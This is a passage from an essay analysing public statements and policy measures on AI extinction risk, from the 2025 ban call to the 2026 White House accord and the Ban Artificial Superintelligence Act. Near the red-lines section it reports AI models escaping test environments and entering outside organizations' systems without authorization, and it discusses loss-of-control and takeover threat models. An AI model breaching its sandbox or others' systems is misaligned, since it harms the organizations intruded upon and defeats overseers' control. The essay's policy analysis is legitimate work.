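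More than 50,000 people had signed by November 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 by mid-2026. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser.

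The preamble gave signatories a wide range of reasons, including people becoming economically obsolete, the loss of freedom, dignity or control, threats to national security, and human extinction. Someone who considers extinction by AI a fantasy could therefore sign because she expects superintelligence to leave most people without work or influence.

The signatories did not agree on what they had asked for. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who had also signed in 2023, wrote that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are reasonable, depending on whether a scientist thinks superintelligence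 can be controlled. One who expects researchers to learn how eventually will see a safety rule with no set end date, and one who thinks control is impossible will see a permanent ban.

The length of the ban therefore depends on who decides that the conditions have been met, which the statement does not specify. An international scientific panel, a national regulator or a vote among researchers could settle the first condition. In each case, someone would have to decide whose opinion counted and how many dissenters a "broad" consensus can include. Scientists at AI companies know the systems best, but they may own shares that would rise sharply if the ban ended. If they were left out, the companies could fairly object that most of the people who build such systems had been excluded.

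For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in AI research, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% were AI safety researchers, and the rest did other work. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

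The 77% figure can't show that so many experts share the fears of Hinton or Bengio, though it sounds like the consensus the 2023 signatories hoped to reveal. In the same sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that engineers should worry about a danger and that newspapers exaggerate it.

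The respondents also disagreed about control, the subject of the first condition. Thirty-five percent agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly. On a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. A panel of safety researchers might therefore find the condition far from met when a panel of academics was close to satisfied. Field found two broad outlooks behind such answers. Some respondents saw AI as a tool people can control, and others saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Reading a short passage about AI risk changed the respondents' opinions very little, so better arguments alone may not produce a consensus.

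The survey is small, and the 9% who worked on safety are about ten people. Field acknowledged that experts who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. That would make the 77% too high. The answers are also going out of date quickly. In this sample, 42% thought that AI better at research than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, and fewer would probably say so now.

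The second condition leaves open which public has to agree. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted developers to stop work on superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or to stop for good. Only 5% supported the existing approach. The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence one day and people who never would, and only the first group could supply the "buy-in". The poll also covered only the United States, and an American majority in favour of lifting the ban would not show that people in Nigeria or Indonesia had consented to a risk they would share.

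The two conditions also appeal to different moral views. The total utilitarian from the earlier example sees no value in the second one itself. If superintelligence were safe and would greatly increase wellbeing, he would regard public reluctance as an obstacle. A Kantian could hold that nobody may impose such a change on people without their agreement, however safe it is. The believer may think that neither scientists nor voters have the authority to permit it. All three can support the ban today, but they would disagree if scientists declared superintelligence safe and the public still opposed it.

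### Thirty-three principles

In March 2026, a coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The coalition's members had written it over several workshops and finalized it after meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes 33 principles under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility and accountability of AI companies.

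*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than forty supporting organizations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Rice, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader endorsed it as individuals, as did AI researchers including Bengio and Russell.

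Two supporters described what they were resisting quite differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, talked about harm to children, lost jobs, and power passing to "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Neither man mentioned extinction in these remarks. A trade unionist would recognize his own concern in what Aguirre said, as the believer in the earlier example would in Toscano's remarks.

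In a poll of Americans that Hardin reports, the principle with the most support, at 83%, was that people must stay in control of AI. The next, at 77%, was that companies must not exploit children or harm their wellbeing through AI that makes them emotionally attached. Hardin doesn't report how many people took part or how the pollsters chose them. The first figure is also hard to interpret because people tend to agree with statements that sound right and involve no sacrifice, and this one doesn't mention giving up cheaper medicine or a lead over China to keep control. When Coleman and colleagues had Americans rank extinction risk against other problems, it came low on the list.

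Many of the principles concern issues other than catastrophe. One would require companies to label automated accounts so that people know whether they are dealing with a bot. Another would make AI executives criminally liable for certain egregious harms. A third is "no AI personhood". Pope Leo also opposes AI personhood, but for the sake of human responsibility rather than survival.

The personhood principle is difficult for utilitarians, who think a happy machine would count as much as a happy human. In Field's survey, 57% of the experts agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. Someone can believe this and still oppose legal personhood, just as people can want to protect animals without letting them sue. But someone who expects AI systems to deserve rights one day has a reason to stay out of this coalition, even if they fear extinction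 as much as its members do.

Adding principles to an agreement can attract some signatories, but each one also gives others a reason to refuse. A teachers' union with no position on superintelligence may join the Declaration because it has strong views about children and chatbots. The principles can also conflict in practice. Keeping humans in charge of the most capable systems might require a powerful regulator, which many who signed to avoid concentrated power would distrust.

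### A statement against one company

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticizes Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's initial public offering took place the next day and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) "yet races to build it first". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

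More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Gary Marcus, who had endorsed the pope's five points a few weeks earlier, also signed, as did Émile Torres, the philosopher who distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said, but they all saw the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good.

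In its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety contrasted Anthropic's safety branding with what the company was building. Constantin summarizes its three main charges. The first is that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it. The second is that in February 2026 the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

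Anthropic had already answered the charge about pausing when it changed the policy. According to Futurism, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In September, after a researcher who had resigned accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

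The statement leaves open whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. Its introduction accuses those rivals of racing too, but singles out Anthropic for using a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. A person could sign while believing that every other leading company is worse. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) and called Anthropic "the most guilty" of them all.

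The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a charge they could also read in opposite ways. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company weakened safety bills. An accelerationist could take the phrase to mean that Anthropic favours rules that burden smaller competitors and makers of open models, and they would want those bills weaker still. Several signatories founded or run AI companies, so some may have had commercial motives too.

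They would have even more trouble agreeing on a remedy. Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for binding laws that would also stop its competitors. Verdon seems very unlikely to support such a law. "Reject" could mean declining to buy the shares, refusing to work there, or voting against politicians the company supports. The Future of Life Institute's announcement quotes a different final demand, to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which isn't in the published text. That wording may come from an earlier draft.

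This agreement was possible because its target was narrow, as Sunstein would have predicted. People who could never have agreed on whether to build superintelligence agreed in their judgment of one company that was trying to build it.

### What the first signatories did next

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed both the 2023 sentence and the 2025 call for a ban, and Bengio and Russell later endorsed the Declaration. For them, each text seems to have been a step in the same direction. But none of the three was among the roughly ninety people named on the MisAnthropic Statement's website at its launch. Agreeing that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't require a view on which company has behaved worst.

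The heads of the leading AI companies signed the first statement but not the later ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight companies. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed the call for a ban, but none of these companies' leaders had. Nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. Peng Zhang of z.AI, a Chinese company, was the only chief executive to sign.

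Altman, Hassabis and Amodei therefore agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority but did not support banning the technology most often blamed for that risk. The companies' later proposals suggest one reason. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily pausing development of the most advanced AI, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that most observers think Anthropic's condition is nearly impossible to meet any time soon.

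Fear of competitors explains why a company would not stop alone, but it doesn't fully explain a refusal to support a ban, since a ban that worked would stop the competitors too. The leaders may have thought no government could enforce one, especially abroad. They may have expected to solve the safety problem by working on ever more capable systems, or had too much money at stake. Their silence on the 2025 text fits all these explanations.

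Some of them signed a milder request the following summer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei signed, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, and Anca Dragan of Google. Schulman and Dragan had also signed the 2023 sentence. Meta's chief scientist for AI signed too, although Meta's leaders had not signed in 2023. The signers were now willing to discuss a slowdown, but they asked only for the means to carry one out.

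By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Two months later, at least four people who had signed the 2023 sentence with him signed the statement against his company: Tribe, McKibben, Hendrycks, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI. Amodei and his critics could all still defend signing the 2023 sentence. He could argue that building advanced AI carefully helps mitigate the risk, and they could answer that he was adding to it.

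These choices match the pattern in the older agreements, where people kept their word most readily when they had little to give up. Chief executives of AI companies signed a sentence that required nothing of their companies, but only a handful of their staff signed the call for a ban, which would have ended the companies' main project. Professors and actors did not show greater commitment by signing that call, since most of them would lose very little under a ban. The employees who signed perhaps gave the most convincing evidence of conviction, because they were asking the government to prohibit their employer's plans.

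### What shared words can do

A sceptic could conclude that these signatures show only that people accept the same words. Amodei signed the 2023 sentence alongside people who later denounced his company. The call for a ban and the MisAnthropic Statement each drew signatures from people who could interpret the text in opposite ways. If agreement matters because it guides action, we learn little from the number of signatures, and the signatories' fame may make it harder to see how little they have settled.

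The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the story of AI destroying humanity comes from the AI industry itself. In his view, companies present their products as so brilliant that only their makers can understand the danger, and journalists then treat those makers as the only experts. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticized how journalists decide who counts as an authority on AI. On this account, a chief executive who signs a warning about extinction is also advertising how powerful his product is.

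Ball's explanation fits some signatories better than others. A company leader might gain from the impression that his product could end the world, but the benefit is less clear for a teachers' union, or for Hinton, who quit his job at Google to speak freely. The MisAnthropic Statement also complicates Ball's argument, because its signatories take the danger seriously while accusing a company of using it for branding.

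The case for the statements is that they change what people can say in public without sounding absurd. In *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the 2023 organizers hoped to move extinction from AI further into the "Overton window", the range of positions the public treats as respectable. The call for a ban followed in 2025, and by September 2026 members of the US Congress had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

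The order of events doesn't prove that the sentence caused any of this. AI systems became much more capable over the same period, and people might have grown alarmed without any open letters. Public attention surged in September 2026 because Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic over the risk that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Ball found it odd that a junior researcher could have such an effect by repeating warnings that others had made for years.

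Those earlier warnings may be part of the explanation, however. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A journalist checking Coxon's claim could find that eminent scientists and Coxon's own former chief executive had said something similar in 2023. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes opposition from the US military, but officials had to respond to a warning they could probably have ignored a few years earlier.

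Critics can also hold speakers to their public statements. They have long quoted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights back at the governments that voted for it, and Anthropic's critics have done the same with its statements. The MisAnthropic Statement opens with the company's warnings about self-improving AI, and Tegmark contrasted what its executives tell the public with what they tell investors. Both accusations of hypocrisy depend on the company having made those warnings.

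This kind of pressure falls hardest on the people who admitted the danger. Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 statement, so nobody can accuse them of going back on it, even though their company was also trying to build superintelligence. If admitting the danger mainly gives a company's opponents evidence against it, other executives may say less.

A public statement also creates more pressure when it is clear what would violate it. An AI company can claim to be mitigating the risk of extinction whatever it builds, so nobody can show that it has violated the 2023 statement. A company that built superintelligence before either condition was met would clearly violate the 2025 statement, but the leaders most able to do that never signed it.

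## Agreement on particular measures

Sunstein advised people who can't agree on a principle to look for something more specific that they can all accept. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied his advice to AI policy. They worried about a split between researchers who study the harm AI already does, for example through biased software or surveillance, and researchers who study what far more capable systems might do later. If the two groups kept competing for attention, officials might treat them as rival interest groups rather than as experts.

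### Present harm and future catastrophe

Stix and Maas saw precedents in two earlier debates. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology specialists argued publicly over what the technology could ever do, and lost a chance to influence policy. Opponents of missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s were more successful. They agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted thirty years.

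The two researchers proposed an incompletely theorized agreement for problems that meet two conditions. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, because evidence is missing or there is too little time to argue it out, and both groups must want to solve the same urgent practical problem. The disagreement over whether a future AI system will threaten humanity is hard to resolve, and officials have to write rules for AI before anyone can settle it.

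They suggested four policy areas where both groups could want the same thing. The first was how scientists publish research that others might misuse, since a paper on language models could help fraudsters today and, later, someone building a much more dangerous system. The second was the international regulation of military AI, where campaigners from both groups had already worked together. The third was protecting public debate from AI-generated disinformation, and the fourth was protecting citizens from opaque systems that shape what they see and want. Researchers focused on the present object to those systems because companies and governments can manipulate people with them, while researchers focused on the long term fear that one generation could use them to impose its values on all later ones.

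Stix and Maas gave three warnings. Such agreements can be brittle, because people who have never discussed their reasons don't know at what point they will stop agreeing. They can end a debate too early, when more argument might have led both groups to a better policy. And careless drafting can produce agreement on a vague principle, for example that developers should ensure responsible AI, instead of a policy such as certification with named safety tests. That would be the worst outcome, because people would stop discussing their differences without getting a usable rule.

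Two years later the groups quarrelled openly. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media so that people can recognize it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In their view, the letter ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power.

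Both sides agreed on marking AI-generated media, but they would not support the same letter, because it also gave reasons, including the question of whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. A letter with only the marking proposal might have attracted both groups.

After the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, an editorial in *Nature* complained that talk of doomsday distracted people from present risks. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments testing this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less worried about present harms, which they still considered more serious. The experiments measured public concern, but the critics also worried about where money and officials' time would go.

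Since then the groups have cooperated mostly by pushing separately for the same result. While the European Union was deciding whether its AI Act should cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, both Gebru's institute and the Future of Life Institute argued that it should. Gebru and her allies wanted developers to answer for harms that begin in training, while the Future of Life Institute was more concerned about dangerous abilities. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 covers these models. In 2025 the US Senate considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Child-safety campaigners, state attorneys general and AI safety groups all opposed it, and senators voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Blocking a bill is easier than writing one because the opponents don't have to agree on what to do instead. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 went further by putting both kinds of concern in one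 text.

In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and four co-authors, from Cambridge and Beijing, had made a similar case for cooperation between East Asia and the West. They argued that cultures don't need common principles for every use of AI, and that people can sometimes agree on a practice while disagreeing about the values behind it. They also thought that real conflicts of value caused less mistrust than misunderstandings, such as the common but mistaken Western belief that China's social credit system gave every citizen a single score. They recommended translating more documents and exchanging researchers. These measures would help less with rivalry, since even governments that understand each other perfectly may each want more powerful AI than the other has.

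### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and in May an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The affirmation appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. It is not a treaty, and neither government can inspect the other's command systems.

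The American and Chinese governments had their own reasons to agree. In the United States only the president can order a nuclear strike, and the Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces, so neither government wants a machine to make the decision. Both also fear an accidental war. Pope Leo would add that humans must never delegate decisions about life. All of them would reject a computer that fired missiles by itself, but they could disagree about using a computer to tell a president whether an attack has begun.

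In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose a government replaced such a system with a far more accurate AI, which the president had never known to be wrong, and the president had ten minutes to decide whether to launch. The president would still give the order, so the government could say it had kept its promise of human control. Someone who supports human control to avoid accidents might welcome the new system because it makes fewer mistakes. Someone who thinks a person must bear the responsibility could object that the president was only confirming the machine's decision.

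The Lima text doesn't settle this, because it mentions only the decision to use the weapons. The United States was more specific in its 2022 nuclear policy, committing to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision, which would include much of the warning system. China made no such commitment in Lima, and no court or joint commission can rule on which reading of the shared text is correct.

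Neither government appears to have withdrawn the affirmation since Biden left office. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They disagreed much more about AI in general. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). About a week later, Trump was still rejecting calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

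In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An army that let a drone choose its own targets in a minor skirmish would violate the first condition but could claim to meet the second.

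The Shenzhen agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its word "involved" is weaker than "control", since a soldier who only watches a screen is involved without having control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The Lima affirmation addresses one of the quickest routes to catastrophe and requires very little of its parties, because neither wanted to give up control of the decision anyway. It does not cover most of the danger from AI. An AI system could trick a president into ordering a strike without formally breaking the rule, and the rule does not apply to an AI system that kills people with an engineered virus. Russia took no part, although it and the United States hold nearly 90% of the world's nuclear warheads.

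### Red lines

Scientists from China and the West have proposed limits that would cover much more. They began meeting in October 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. None should act to increase its own power unduly, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

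In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines as world leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly. Supporters included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. As of early December, governments showed no sign of meeting that deadline.

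The organizers of the Global Call gave examples of possible red lines rather than a final list. The examples ranged from mass surveillance and social scoring to self-replicating AI and AI control of nuclear weapons, so they covered concerns of both groups that Stix and Maas wanted to bring together. People can also support red lines more easily before anyone has decided where to draw them.

Some recent incidents are hard to judge against the Beijing group's line on cyberattacks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their tests. The scientists had ruled out systems able to cause serious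 losses, so a model could cross the line without anyone losing money. But a company could reply that entering a system by mistake is not an attack, or that its model could not do serious damage without help.

People's answers would probably depend on why they wanted the line. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control would treat an unplanned intrusion as a serious violation even if it did no damage. Someone worried about theft and fraud might not treat it as serious until there was a victim.

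The line on self-improvement could be harder to apply. If an AI system wrote a thousand changes to its successor's code and an engineer approved them all in one afternoon, she would have given explicit approval without understanding most of them. The total utilitarian from the earlier example would ask whether tests showed the successor was safe. The believer might think no engineer had the right to approve such a thing at all.

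Supporters of the Global Call wanted an independent body to oversee a future treaty, along with a clear list of prohibitions and ways to verify that countries complied. No such body exists. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

The five Beijing lines would cover a large part of the danger of extinction, since an AI system that set out to kill everyone would probably have to cross at least one of them. They offer less protection against permanent disempowerment, because people might willingly hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that made better decisions than they did. This could happen without anyone hiding anything or attacking anyone, and it would be hard to say when the systems' power had grown "unduly".

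### Auditors under the White House accord

Leading AI companies have accepted a different measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. This monitoring should cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes what they find.

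The signatories wanted different things from this arrangement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, said that safety "is how trust is earned". Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself.

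They also had different ideas of what they had agreed to. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves but also said they would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The four layers mostly describe self-policing, because each company's auditor reports to that company's directors.

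These differences could affect which auditors the companies choose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that mainly wants to reassure customers could hire a firm that helped design its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them, while a company that fears losing control of its models could give outsiders broad access. Both could say they had complied. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the problem she describes is real. Stix and Maas had hoped for certification with named safety tests, but the accord provides for inspectors without naming the tests.

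In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 January 2027 each should also have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

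In doubtful cases each company's directors will decide, and they have both a duty to the company and an interest in safety. Outside auditors should still help. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives will find it harder to ignore a warning that an outsider has also given to the board. But none of the four layers specifies a level of risk at which a company must stop training a model. An auditor could truthfully report that every control was working as intended even if the controls were too weak for the danger.

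The accord also leaves out some powerful companies, because Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. Its text allows for later laws or regulations, and the auditors' findings could show legislators what to require. But legislators might decide that having auditors is enough, as Sacks seemed to. That would fit Stix and Maas's second warning, that an early agreement can end a debate that might have produced a better policy.

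### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter measure, which has not become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and such systems would then need federal approval before deployment. A company that broke the ban would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

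Sanders and Casar said they wanted to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This combines a complaint about who has power over AI with a fear that humans will lose control of it. Some employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe and that a ban would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future".

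Neither Cerón Uribe nor Scholz gave a reason for a permanent ban. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, both might want Congress to lift the ban, while people who think no one should ever build one would want to keep it. The 2025 call for a prohibition had avoided this dispute by setting conditions for ending the ban. Sanders and Casar made their bill clearer by making the ban permanent, but they also gave some of the 2025 signers a reason to oppose it.

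What the ban covers would depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. The difference matters because a lawyer could argue that the leading AI systems already match people at a broad range of tasks. If that argument succeeded, the bill would ban products that companies sell today, which some supporters would welcome and others would consider a mistake.

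The summary's definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This would cover an obedient system that a would-be dictator could use, as well as one that acts on its own, so it addresses both fears in the sponsors' slogan. But undermining one government is very different from disempowering humanity, and an official could apply that clause to systems that pose no such threat to the rest of the world.

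The new department would decide doubtful cases, with advice from a board of experts. The other three measures have no comparable authority. Since AI researchers disagree about how far people can control such systems, the decisions would depend heavily on whom the government appointed.

This bill is the broadest of the four measures, but its weakness is that American law would not stop a laboratory in another country, such as China. The bill would therefore commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. A treaty to halt superintelligence would need the consent of governments that have so far agreed only to much weaker measures.

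### How well Sunstein's advice has worked

The record gives Sunstein some support. Trump and Xi could agree on human involvement in military decisions while disagreeing about restrictions on AI. Amodei and Huang could sign the same text about auditors. None of them had to agree on how dangerous AI is or why human survival matters.

However, these agreements cover narrow subjects in broad terms. "Human control" and "independent" leave as much to later interpreters as Sunstein's example of "a margin of safety". The parties avoided an argument about principles, but they will face much of it again when they decide what those words require.

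As with the older agreements, how much each measure demands explains who accepted it at least as well as its narrowness does. Biden and Xi affirmed a power that their governments wanted to keep, and the accord requires companies to hire people and hold meetings. The Ban Act would end some companies' most ambitious projects, and the AI company staff Cappelletti quotes in support of it are not executives. Four measures are too few to tell the two explanations apart. But the 14-day limit on embryo research was very exact and still won wide support, so people don't seem to avoid exact rules as such.

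Supporters of narrow measures can answer that several can be combined. A rule on nuclear weapons, a set of red lines and a system of audits would together cover much more than any of them alone. They would still share some gaps. None of the three clearly addresses people gradually giving up power to AI systems that behave well, which is one way permanent disempowerment could happen. The accord also has no Chinese signatories, and no government backs the red lines.

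Sunstein's judges have to explain how each new case differs from those already settled, so their narrow rulings can add up to a body of law. Nobody does this for the nuclear affirmation or the red lines, and under the accord six boards will make separate decisions that need not agree. The companies did promise to meet regularly to establish standards, according to Mascellino. If they also published their auditors' findings and treated them as precedents, they could gradually give words such as "independent" a shared meaning.

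## Whether AI successors would make human extinction acceptable

Suppose humans die out or lose all power, and conscious AI systems succeed them. These successors have friends, make discoveries and enjoy their lives far more than people ever did. Some people would not call this a catastrophe. They could still sign the best-known warning about AI to protect intelligent life of any kind, because the 2023 statement refers to "the risk of extinction from AI" without the word "human".

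On most of the views described earlier, it matters how humans go extinct. If AI systems killed everyone, the parent would lose her children, and the successors' happiness would not make up for it. A Kantian would say nobody may kill people to make room for happier beings. If people freely stopped having children, the believer and Johann Frick would still object, but the parent would not. Riedener's Thomist arguments don't settle the question, because he limited his conclusion to extinction without a successor. Total utilitarians have the strongest reason to accept the replacement of humans, since they care about the total amount of wellbeing, not who has it.

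### Minds that get more out of less

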